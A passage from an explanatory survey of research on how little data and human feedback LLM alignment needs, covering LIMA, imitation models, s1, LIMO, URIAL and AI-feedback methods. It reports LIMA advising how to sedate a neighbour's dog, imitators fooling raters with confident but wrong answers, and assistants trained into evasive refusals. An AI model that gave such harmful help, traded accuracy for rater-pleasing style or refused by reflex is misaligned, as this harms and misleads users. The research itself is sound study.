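The main test covered only single replies, and none of the 1,000 demonstrations was a conversation. In six of ten live conversations with the researchers, LIMA stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. The researchers then wrote 10 dialogues, adapted 20 more from Stack Exchange comment threads, and trained a new version from the base model on all 1,030 examples. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46.

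LLaMA probably learned how conversations work during pretraining, since thirty dialogues are too few to teach it much, and needed only a signal that conversation was now expected. Six examples with elaborate formatting instructions had a similar effect on structured documents. LIMA could then write a marketing plan with the requested headings, although none of its examples was a marketing plan. In both cases, however, someone first had to notice the failure and write examples to address it.

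### Variety, quality and quantity

To find out why so few examples worked, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on different datasets. ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 6.

Training on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples produced better answers than training on 2,000 examples from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. The researchers attributed this to the variety of the Stack Exchange prompts, but acknowledged that the two sites differ in other ways. Removing the quality filters from the Stack Exchange data lowered the score by half a point. Making the filtered set up to 16 times larger did not improve the answers.

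The last result is the best known, but the grading scale weakens it. ChatGPT was told to give a 4 to an answer that is clear, complete and detailed but somewhat repetitive, and a 6 only to one with a logical layout that explicitly uses headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A model can learn to use bullet points from very few examples, and any later gain in accuracy might barely affect the grade. All the added examples also came from Stack Exchange, so the experiment did not test whether 32,000 examples of many kinds would beat 2,000.

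### Thirteen safety examples

Thirteen of LIMA's training prompts were toxic or malicious. The researchers wrote answers that refused some or all of the request and explained why. They checked LIMA's answers to 30 sensitive prompts in the test set and judged 80% of them safe. Ten of those 30 prompts had malicious intent, and LIMA handled only six of the ten safely.

Ten prompts are too few to give a reliable rate, since six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. The pattern of failures is more informative. LIMA refused to give a celebrity's address, but it was more likely to give unsafe answers when the harmful purpose was only implied. One user, annoyed by a neighbour's barking dog, asked what to slip into its food that would "look natural", and LIMA recommended a sedating antihistamine and explained how to give it.

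The researchers did not compare LIMA with a version trained without the 13 examples, so it is unclear how much those examples contributed. They say that LIMA was less robust than a commercial product and that an adversarial prompt or an unlucky sample could produce a weak answer. The 1,000 examples did very well on style, but four unsafe answers to ten malicious requests would be unacceptable in a public assistant.

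### When raters reward style

The same month, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed how well a model can do on a test like LIMA's through style alone. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, mostly taken from conversations that users had posted online. Many open projects were then using this method as a cheap way to try to catch up with OpenAI.

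Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests with known answers, which covered general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitators did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, before imitation training and 15 after it, compared with 31 for ChatGPT.

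The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator 81% of the time. The base model used an authoritative tone in 57% of its answers, and that imitator in 98%. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitator both explained the difference between two reinforcement learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct, but the imitator's was completely wrong. Crowd workers who lack the expertise or time to check easily miss such a difference.

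More imitation data did not help much, and ratings soon levelled off, but a larger base model improved both ratings and test scores. A narrow dataset worked better than a broad one. Training on 6,000 short factual questions and answers generated by ChatGPT raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions from 20 to 27.

Gudibande and colleagues did not test LIMA, so their study doesn't show that its answers were inaccurate. LIMA's demonstrations came mainly from people, many with expertise. However, its headline figures relied on the same kind of raters and comparisons as that study. Agreement among LIMA's raters was about 82%, but they may all have favored a confident tone.

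Imitation did transfer some of ChatGPT's caution. The imitation models learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does, and their text became less toxic on a standard test as the imitation data increased. A developer who copies a well-behaved assistant can thus benefit from the original developer's human feedback without collecting more. However, avoiding toxic text, which is all the test measures, is only a small part of safe behaviour.

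### A thousand reasoning examples

In early 2025, two groups applied LIMA's approach to competition mathematics. They wanted to match models such as OpenAI's o1, which write a long chain of reasoning before answering and were trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered about 59,000 difficult questions and had a Gemini model write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They discarded badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could solve. They then sampled from the rest across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces, until they had 1,000 examples. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

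The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition with 30 problems, MATH500 has 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. The settings differed slightly between some rows.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 examples picked at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
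| The selected 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |
| The selected 1,000 questions with new traces from DeepSeek's r1 | 56.7 | 94.4 | 60.6 |

This comparison is a cleaner test of quantity than LIMA's comparison with Alpaca, because the small set is part of the large one and the same model wrote all the traces. The model trained on 59 times as many examples solved one more AIME problem. However, 30 problems are too few to measure a small difference, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of using the full set runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better. Careful selection appears to have gained four AIME problems over random selection, but on GPQA Diamond the interval for that comparison includes zero.

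DeepSeek had fine-tuned a Qwen model of the same size on about 800,000 examples, and Muennighoff and colleagues report two different scores for it on AIME 2024. In their main results it scores 72.6%, far ahead of s1. It scores only 58.3% in an appendix table, barely ahead of the 56.7% achieved by the version of s1 trained on r1's traces. The other 799,000 examples therefore made either a large improvement or almost none, depending on which measurement is right.

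*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained the same starting model on only 817 examples. The resulting model scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 and averaged 72.8% over ten tests. The starting model averaged 58.3% after training on 114,000 examples from one public dataset, and 32.3% after training on 100,000 from another, below the 49.9% it averaged with no extra training. As with Alpaca, the datasets differed in much more than size. LIMO's problems were harder, and its solutions had more thorough explanations and checks of their steps.

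A small dataset can also take a lot of work to assemble. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and used several AI models to filter out the ones that were too easy. They gathered solutions from official sources, human experts and AI models, and all the researchers helped examine them. Neither project tested whether its model refused harmful requests or behaved well in unfamiliar situations.

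### Small against large on newer models

Selection also seems to work for ordinary instructions. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.1 8B and a Mistral model on a selected 10% of a dataset beat training them on all of it in nearly every evaluation. This suggests that many examples in the full set were redundant or poor, as the LIMA team would have predicted.

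Other work suggests that part of the advantage of small datasets comes from repetition. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained recent base models on reasoning examples while holding the number of training steps constant. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained on 400 examples 128 times beat one trained on 51,200 examples once by 12 to 26 percentage points on three reasoning tests.

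Much of the difference came from learning to finish answers, since a model can't give a correct answer if it never finishes. After a single pass through the data, the Olmo model finished its answer within the length limit only 24% of the time, compared with 89% after 32 passes. Finishing is a matter of format, and repeating a few examples taught it better than showing many examples once.

Extra examples could still help when the number of passes was held constant. After 16 passes, increasing the number of mathematics examples from 400 to 1,600 raised average accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5% when an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had written the solutions, but accuracy stayed at about 21% when a 0.6-billion-parameter model had written them.

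Two other sets of experiments found steady gains from more data. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) increased the number of examples from 5,000 to 15,000 in two specialised subjects, and the error in predicting unseen answers fell by about 20% for leasing and 8% for security. In *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025), a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters kept improving as its instruction set grew.

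Prediction error is a questionable guide to answer quality. LIMA's answers improved during training while its predictions on unseen text got worse, and Kopiczko and colleagues saw reasoning scores rise as the same kind of error increased. Still, a developer who needs a model to master leasing has good reason to want more than 1,000 examples. The evidence for very small datasets is strongest when the model already has the knowledge and has to learn how to present or use it.

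### Better base models, or better authors?

The number of examples has not really fallen since 2023, when LIMA used 1,000. The later paper s1 also used 1,000, but that many examples could now bring out long mathematical reasoning as well as a helpful manner.

Ye and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that pretraining made the difference. They trained an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but it was pretrained on poorer data, particularly in mathematics and code. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 57.1% for the newer model.

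The newer model scored 16.5% before this training, which was already higher than the older one scored after it. That head start doesn't explain the whole gap, because the newer model also gained about 41 points from the 817 examples, while the older one finished at 10% and so can't have gained more than 10 points. Alibaba had also post-trained the two models differently, which might account for some of the difference. Nobody checked whether 8,000 or 80,000 examples would have let the older model catch up.

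A model's size alone seems to matter less than what it has learned. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tripling the data cut the prediction error by nearly the same percentage in Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. If larger models needed fewer examples, one might expect extra data to help them less, but the benefit did not shrink over this modest range of sizes.

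*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) groups LIMA, s1 and LIMO together as evidence that adapting a pretrained model takes little data. They differ as evidence of how much human feedback an assistant needs, because LIMA started from a base model, while s1 and LIMO started from models that could already follow instructions. The example counts for s1 and LIMO leave out any human feedback used in that earlier training. Kopiczko and colleagues trained models that had no prior instruction tuning, so their results are better evidence that a few hundred reasoning examples can have a large effect.

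The source and quality of the examples matter too. When Muennighoff and colleagues kept their 1,000 questions but replaced Gemini's traces with ones from DeepSeek's r1, their model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five levels of quality, and training on the best instead of the worst raised the score on AIME 2024 by about 15 points.

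Quality in this sense depends surprisingly little on whether the answer is right. An automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the answers in s1's original dataset as correct. Kopiczko and colleagues found that training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on solutions with right ones. They suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems, which may have been more useful to learn from. So for teaching a model to reason at length, the form of a trace may matter more than its final answer. These experiments did not test demonstrations with wrong answers about medicine or safety, which could be much more damaging.

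People wrote most of LIMA's answers, but an AI model wrote every reasoning trace in s1. A developer who follows s1 can avoid paying for human demonstrations, but only because another developer has already built a model that reasons well. DeepSeek, for example, trained r1 in several stages, with reinforcement learning on millions of samples.

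## Does alignment training change only style?

Post-training changes a model's style quickly and with very little data. It also makes the model more accurate on mathematics and multi-step questions, and accuracy keeps rising long after the style has settled. Researchers disagree about whether this refutes the superficial alignment hypothesis, partly because they interpret the hypothesis differently. A more precise definition from 2026 is compatible with both views. On school mathematics, a few hundred bytes of adaptation can take a good base model most of the way to its final accuracy, but the last few points need hundreds of times as much.

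### One hypothesis, three claims

In the LIMA paper, Zhou and colleagues hypothesised that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue forum posts, news reports, jokes and exam papers because its training data contained all of them. On this view, post-training only makes the model favour helpful answers over other kinds of text.

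Others have since defended the hypothesis on different grounds. Vergara-Browne and colleagues sort the arguments into three claims. The first, from LIMA, is that little data suffices. The second is that few parameters need to change. The popular technique LoRA, for example, freezes the model and trains small added matrices that amount to less than 1% of its parameters. The third is that a well-written prompt can align a model without further training.

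One of these claims can be true without the others. Someone using LoRA might still train those few parameters on a million comparisons, so the second claim isn't directly relevant to how much human feedback a developer needs. The other two are, since a small dataset or a short prompt takes people less time to write.

### Comparing models token by token

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined how post-training affects each choice of token. They had an aligned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable next token. For each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and recorded how it ranked the aligned model's next token. They called a position "unshifted" if the token ranked first, "marginal" if it ranked second or third, and "shifted" if it ranked lower.

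For Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, 77.7% of positions in its answers to 1,000 questions were unshifted, and another 14.5% were marginal. The results were similar for two models trained with supervised fine-tuning only. Shifted tokens made up 5% to 8% of answers, and many were words like "However", "Thank", "Here" and "cannot", which set the tone of an answer or begin a refusal. Facts mostly appeared at unshifted positions. In an answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and the details of its weight and length were all tokens that the base model ranked first. The base and aligned models differed most near the start of an answer.

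The ranking is a coarse measure. After the words "two American comic book" in an answer about Superman's creators, the base model gave "writers" a probability of 58% and "artists" 13%, while the aligned model gave them 45% and 48%. This large change counts as marginal because "artists" ranked third in the base model's list.

The method also helps the base model a great deal, because at every position the base model continues text that the aligned model has written. On its own, a base model may repeat the question or invent new ones. The experiment therefore shows that the base model can usually continue a good answer, but not that it would produce one by itself.

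A small share of tokens can also decide whether an answer is right. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. Llama-2-chat correctly added $204, $160 and $330 to get $694, but the base model's first choice for the leading digit was 8. Nearly all the other differences between the two models' choices in that answer were in phrasing.

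### An assistant made from a prompt

If post-training mainly adds a few stylistic words, a prompt might supply them instead. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt, called URIAL, which contains a short set of rules and three example questions with answers. It is 671 words long and the same for every user. The answers open with a friendly acknowledgement, use a numbered list where that suits the question, and end with a summary. In one example, the user asks how best to torture a friend who stole some money, and the assistant declines, sympathises and suggests going to the authorities.

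The team tested the prompt on 800 ordinary instructions and 200 malicious ones. GPT-4 graded the answers to the ordinary ones from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the answers to the malicious ones for safety. Across all six scores, the Llama-2 70B base model averaged 3.33 with a plain template and 4.74 with URIAL, compared with 4.67 for Meta's RLHF version. Mistral 7B with URIAL also beat its fine-tuned counterpart, by 4.63 to 4.44. The weaker Llama-2 7B scored 4.33 with URIAL, below its RLHF version's 4.47.

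When people compared answers to 100 of the instructions, they rated about three-quarters of the pairs as ties. They preferred the answer produced with URIAL's prompt in 16.5% of pairs and the 70B RLHF model's answer in 8.4%.

URIAL needs no new human feedback, but its design draws on feedback that others collected. Lin and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT and similar assistants often answer with lists, presumably because human raters had rewarded lists, and wrote their examples to match. They took the rules from the system prompt that Meta recommends for Llama-2-chat. Three examples were enough partly because earlier developers had learned what people like from large numbers of human judgments. Lin and colleagues don't recommend URIAL as a general replacement for training, and they expect that coding, mathematics and agent tasks may still require training.

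### What happens on the second question

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried URIAL on more base models. They used MT-Bench, a standard test in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 marks each answer out of 10.

| Base model | URIAL, first answer | Fine-tuned version, first answer | URIAL, second answer | Fine-tuned version, second answer |
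|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL won on the first answer only with Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their own tests. It lost on the second answer with every model. The official versions of the newer models also led by more, which could mean that post-training improved between 2023 and 2024 while the prompt stayed the same.

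Some of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings, not its examples. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With the same settings and no prompt, the Mistral 7B v0.2 base model scored 6.61 on the first answer, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Without those settings, the base model's answers were often much worse, whereas the fine-tuned version did about equally well under every setting. One effect of fine-tuning is therefore to make good answers so probable that the model usually produces them even when the sampling settings are poorly chosen.

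The content of the examples mattered as well as their style. Llama-3.1 8B scored 7.81 with a six-example prompt. When Zhao and colleagues paired each answer with the next question instead of its own, the score fell to 2.13, well below the 6.25 the model got with no examples.

Adding examples improved the first answer only up to somewhere between 10 and 30 examples. It made the second answer worse, eventually worse than with no prompt. All the examples were single exchanges, and the model apparently copied that pattern too closely. Two-turn examples raised Llama-3.1 8B's second-answer score from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, still a point below the fine-tuned version.

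Zhao and colleagues also used the same examples for prompting and for fine-tuning. On Mistral 7B, the two methods gave first answers of nearly equal quality with up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning did better with more. On Llama-3.1 8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to catch up. On second answers, however, fine-tuning improved with more data, even though its examples, too, were all single exchanges. This favours fine-tuning for a developer who cares about situations missing from the examples, although a follow-up question is a very mild change of situation. Zhao and colleagues did not test safety.

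### Accuracy keeps rising after style has settled

MT-Bench scores depend on a judge's opinion. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) used tasks with checkable results in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on school mathematics, programming, following instructions and questions that require several steps, with datasets ranging from 100 examples to several thousand. Performance P grew with the number of examples D roughly as

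P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The formula must fail eventually, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but they saw no early plateau of the kind that LIMA's results would suggest.

To see what was improving, the team had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers on mathematics and multi-step questions by type of mistake. Most of the improvement in formatting came with the first 100 examples. Mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the number of examples grew to the full datasets of 7,500 mathematics problems and 2,700 multi-step questions.

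They also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics version 46.5%. But GPT-4o, using the judging instructions from the LIMA paper, preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24%. A developer relying on that judge for mathematics would therefore have picked the less accurate model. On multi-step questions the judge did prefer the more accurate model, so it does not always favor style over correctness.

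Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. Their results are strong evidence against the claim that a few examples get a model to its best performance, but weaker evidence against the claim that capabilities come from pretraining. They acknowledge that extra examples might teach a model to use its existing abilities more reliably. They also found that the base model that was better before fine-tuning stayed better at every dataset size, and that larger models gained more from additional data. Both findings suggest that pretraining sets much of the limit on performance.

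Their test of new knowledge is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. They collected 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's training data ended and wrote questions about them. They then supplied the missing facts, either through training or in the prompt. A model they had first trained on multi-step questions used these facts better than the base model did. Post-training can evidently help a model use facts that were not in its pretraining data.

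### Separating style from the rest

Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. A language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, and its final layer converts that list into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze all of the base model except the final layer, then trained that layer to match the aligned model's probabilities. The modified model can favour different words, but everything it computes before the final layer stays the same. They call whatever the model gains from this training "superficial knowledge".

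The table shows their results for Llama-2 7B. For toxicity and harm, lower is better.

| Version | School mathematics, % correct | Truthful and informative answers, % | Toxicity score | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7 | 34 | 0.77 | 3.84 |
| With the URIAL prompt | 4.9 | 41 | 0.00 | 1.29 |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's examples | 5.8 | 42 | 0.86 | 4.63 |
| Final layer changed | 14.0 | 66 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
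| Llama-2-chat | 23.0 | 68 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Averaged over the 7B and 13B models, the new final layer recovered 58% of the improvement in mathematics and 78% of the improvement in truthfulness. Part of the gain in mathematics came from setting out the solution in steps. In the shopping problem above, the model with the new layer opened much as Llama-2-chat did and worked out the three costs correctly, but then incorrectly wrote $894. The remaining gap appears to involve calculation and use of context, which a change in word choice can't improve.

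On the two safety tests, the final layer recovered the entire improvement. This suggests that the base model could already distinguish these harmful questions from ordinary ones, and that Meta's training only had to teach it to refuse them. It also means that a model can pass these tests by changing only its word choice. The test questions were openly harmful, so the result doesn't show whether such a change would be enough when the harm is less obvious.

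The LIMA row shows a risk of using small datasets. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on 1,000 good examples made it more harmful than the base model by this measure, and the same happened with the 13B model. This is probably because a base model often fails to answer questions properly, whether harmful or harmless, and training it to be helpful makes it better at answering both. URIAL did far better, perhaps because one of its three examples is a refusal.

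Chen and colleagues' method copies an aligned model that someone has already trained, so it doesn't replace the feedback needed to train that model. The "superficial" part isn't small, either. Llama-2 7B's final layer has about 131 million parameters, and storing a 16-bit change to each would take about 260 megabytes.

### Measuring adaptation in bits

These studies measure superficiality in examples, parameters and shares of tokens, which makes them hard to compare. Vergara-Browne and colleagues convert everything into the length of a computer program. They define a task T as a collection of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of reaching an average score δ on the task, with the model's weights θ available for free, is

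C(Tδ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many useful tasks, a program that scores high must be very long without the model but can be short with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can reach at each program length, without choosing a cut-off for "short" or for a "high" score.

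No procedure can find the shortest program in general, but any program that works gives an upper limit on its length. They built programs in three ways, one for each claim about superficiality. Some contain a prompt, others contain training examples and the code to fine-tune on them, and others contain the parameters of an adapter such as LoRA. They used the language model itself to compress the text in these programs. A token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log2(p) bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about ten. Text that the model predicts well therefore takes few bits. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among those of middle length, and adapters among the longest.

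Their clearest case is GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems that Raghavendra and colleagues also used. Without adaptation, the three base models they tested each solved at most 29.6% of the problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, or the size of about 90 words of plain English text) raised the largest model, OLMo3-32B, to 72.2%. Their code for running a prompt takes 3,704 bits alone, so if this program was one of the prompts, the prompt's text compressed to 654 bits, or 82 bytes.

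Raising the score another 6.2 points, to 78.4%, took a program about 275 times as long, with about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes). Even longer programs brought no substantial improvement.

Translation showed a similar early jump, with a program of 3,992 bits raising Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a measure of overlap with reference translations from English into French. The models needed slightly over 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores on a test of following instructions that software can check, such as avoiding commas.

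Both camps' results fit on such a curve. Lin and colleagues studied the left end, where a short prompt brings a large improvement. Raghavendra and colleagues studied points further right, where accuracy keeps rising but more slowly. Whether adaptation is "superficial" depends on the score a developer wants, which the original hypothesis did not specify.

### What pretraining and post-training each contribute

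Vergara-Browne and colleagues then drew the curves for two smaller models at different stages of training. With random parameters, Olmo3-7B scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K with any program they tried. After pretraining it could reach 67.6%, but only with a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made very little difference. This suggests that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it.

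A score can be possible to reach but still require a very long program. After pretraining, SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed a program of about 50 billion bits to reach its best GSM8K score, 58.4%. That is about the size of the model at 16 bits per parameter, so the program in effect replaced all the weights.

The post-trained SmolLM3 reached 82.8%. A program applied to the base model could match this score by containing all the post-trained weights. Such a program would ignore the base model, so its success would not show that the base model already had the ability. The curves show only what the tested methods achieved.

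Both models' post-training data also included material for GSM8K and the instruction-following test, which probably made the curves look flatter. The step from the pretrained to the post-trained model also seems to include a middle stage of training, which for SmolLM3 used another 3.2 trillion tokens. That stage may account for some of the effect.

### A short program can be expensive to find

Task complexity measures the length of a program but doesn't include the work needed to find it. A short program can be hard to find, just as a safe's combination may be only a few digits long but take thousands of attempts to guess. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained their adapters on a full dataset, which for mathematics had 395,000 examples, and tried many settings to get the best results. They counted only the finished adapter towards the program's length, and left out the Python software the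 program uses.

Searching for a better prompt can take many evaluations. Zhao and colleagues tested 100 candidates for a fourth example to add to URIAL, scored each resulting prompt on MT-Bench, and kept the one that raised Llama-3.1 8B's first-answer score from 6.95 to 7.61. GPT-4-Turbo did the scoring. If people had done it, the search would have needed thousands of human judgments to add one example to the prompt.

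The same definition shows why these results do not carry over to safety. To estimate a task's complexity, a researcher needs a collection of inputs and a way to score the outputs. Mathematics problems have known answers, translations have references, and a program can check for commas. No one has a comparable scoring rule for safe conduct, and developers have not thought to include the situations that matter most. If a short program made a model refuse every question on a list of harmful requests, the task would have low complexity for that list, but the program might not make the model refuse a request in which the harm is only implied.

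## Can an AI's judgments replace human comparisons?

When no program can recognise a good answer, developers can have a language model compare answers in place of people. Researchers call training on these comparisons reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In the most direct test, people liked RLAIF models about as much as models trained on human comparisons, and rated the RLAIF models' answers harmless more often. But many AI judges were themselves trained partly on earlier human comparisons. AI feedback clearly reduces the need for new human comparisons, but it is not yet known how well it would work without the earlier ones.

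### How Constitutional AI works

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's judgments, guided by a short list of written principles, but kept human comparisons for helpfulness. Anthropic's earlier project on helpful and harmless assistants had collected both kinds of label from crowdworkers.

The team first produced demonstrations. They had trained an assistant with RLHF on helpfulness alone, so it tended to comply with harmful requests, and they gave it prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one example, a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommended an app. The team then told it to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it wrote that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When told to rewrite the answer without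 the harmful content, it advised against hacking.

Each principle at this stage consisted of an instruction to critique and an instruction to revise. The team wrote 16 principles, drew one at random for each round, and ran four rounds on each of 182,831 prompts. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts and a model wrote the rest. The team then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with the helpful assistant's answers to ordinary requests.

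Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but the first revision usually removed most of the harmful content anyway. With large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well. Using more principles did not improve harmlessness scores, though Bai and colleagues thought it made the answers more varied.

The rest of the procedure is RLHF with a model as the labeller instead of people. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. Another model, the feedback model, received the conversation, a principle for choosing between responses, and the two responses as options A and B. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The team used the probability that the feedback model gave each option as its label, so if the model gave A 80%, the label for A was 0.8 instead of 1. These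 graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones.

A reward model then learned from 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43% of the comparisons. Reinforcement learning against that reward model produced the final assistant.

In a variant, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing. A model that has argued for one answer tends to give it a probability close to 100%, so the team limited the labels to between 40% and 60% to keep any single judgment from pushing two scores far apart. Without the limit, the trained assistant gave more extreme responses.

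### A test with new instructions

Crowdworkers held conversations in which two models each offered a reply, and chose between the replies. They made 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness. In these comparisons, the models trained on AI labels were clearly more harmless than those trained on human labels, with little loss of helpfulness.

This comparison was somewhat unfair to the human labels. In the earlier project, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", and the assistant trained on their labels learned to be evasive. For the new test, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer a reply that explained its objections over an equally harmless but evasive one. Crowdworkers therefore judged the human-labelled assistant under different instructions from those used to collect its training labels. Human labels collected under the new instructions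 might have closed some of the gap.

AI labels also let a developer who changes the instructions relabel everything without hiring anyone. The team used this when over-trained models began adding phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to hostile prompts. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the replies seemed to improve, although they judged this only by reading samples.

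### The same pairs, labelled by people and by a model

Comparing human and AI labels properly requires holding everything else fixed, as Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) did at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They used existing human comparisons for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, with data from Stiennon and colleagues, and helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, both with data from Anthropic. A large model, PaLM 2 L, labelled the same pairs of responses that people had. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a copy of a much smaller PaLM 2 model.

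The judge's prompt contained instructions, the source text or conversation, and the two candidates. In some versions, the judge wrote out its reasoning first. The researchers recorded the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2", repeated the query with the candidates in the opposite order, and averaged the results.

Three people assessed each of about 2,000 sets of responses. The table shows how often they preferred the first model in each row, before and after a statistical adjustment for response length. SFT here means the model before reinforcement learning.

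| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, length-adjusted | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The head-to-head win rates of 50% and 52% did not differ significantly from an even split. For harmless dialogue, raters marked each response separately as harmless or harmful. They judged 88% of the RLAIF model's responses harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT.

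The AI labels did as well even though the reward model trained on them was worse at predicting the original labellers' preferences. On held-out human comparisons of summaries, it was right 74.2% of the time, against 79.3% for the reward model trained on human labels. The gap was wider for helpful dialogue, at 67.8% against 76.0%. One explanation is that the human-trained reward model had also learned habits peculiar to those labellers, which would raise its accuracy on their other labels without making the assistant better.

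*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) gives another reason to be wary of judging a labeller by its accuracy. A reward model beat the paper's AI judge on a standard test, but models fine-tuned on the reward model's labels became significantly worse. The surest way to evaluate a source of labels is to train an assistant on them and have people assess the assistant.

Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports a much larger difference. AI labelling cost ¥0.35 per prompt, while human labelling cost about ¥150, with three annotators labelling each of many pairs. Combining human and AI labels did not help in the Google experiment. A summariser trained on both beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone, a difference within the margin of error.

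All of these tests used posts and conversations from the same datasets as the training prompts, so they don't show which of the two kinds of label would produce better behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The researchers also used a language model's verdicts to help choose the final version of each trained model, so even the RLHF model depended partly on AI judgment.

### Why harmlessness may suit an AI judge

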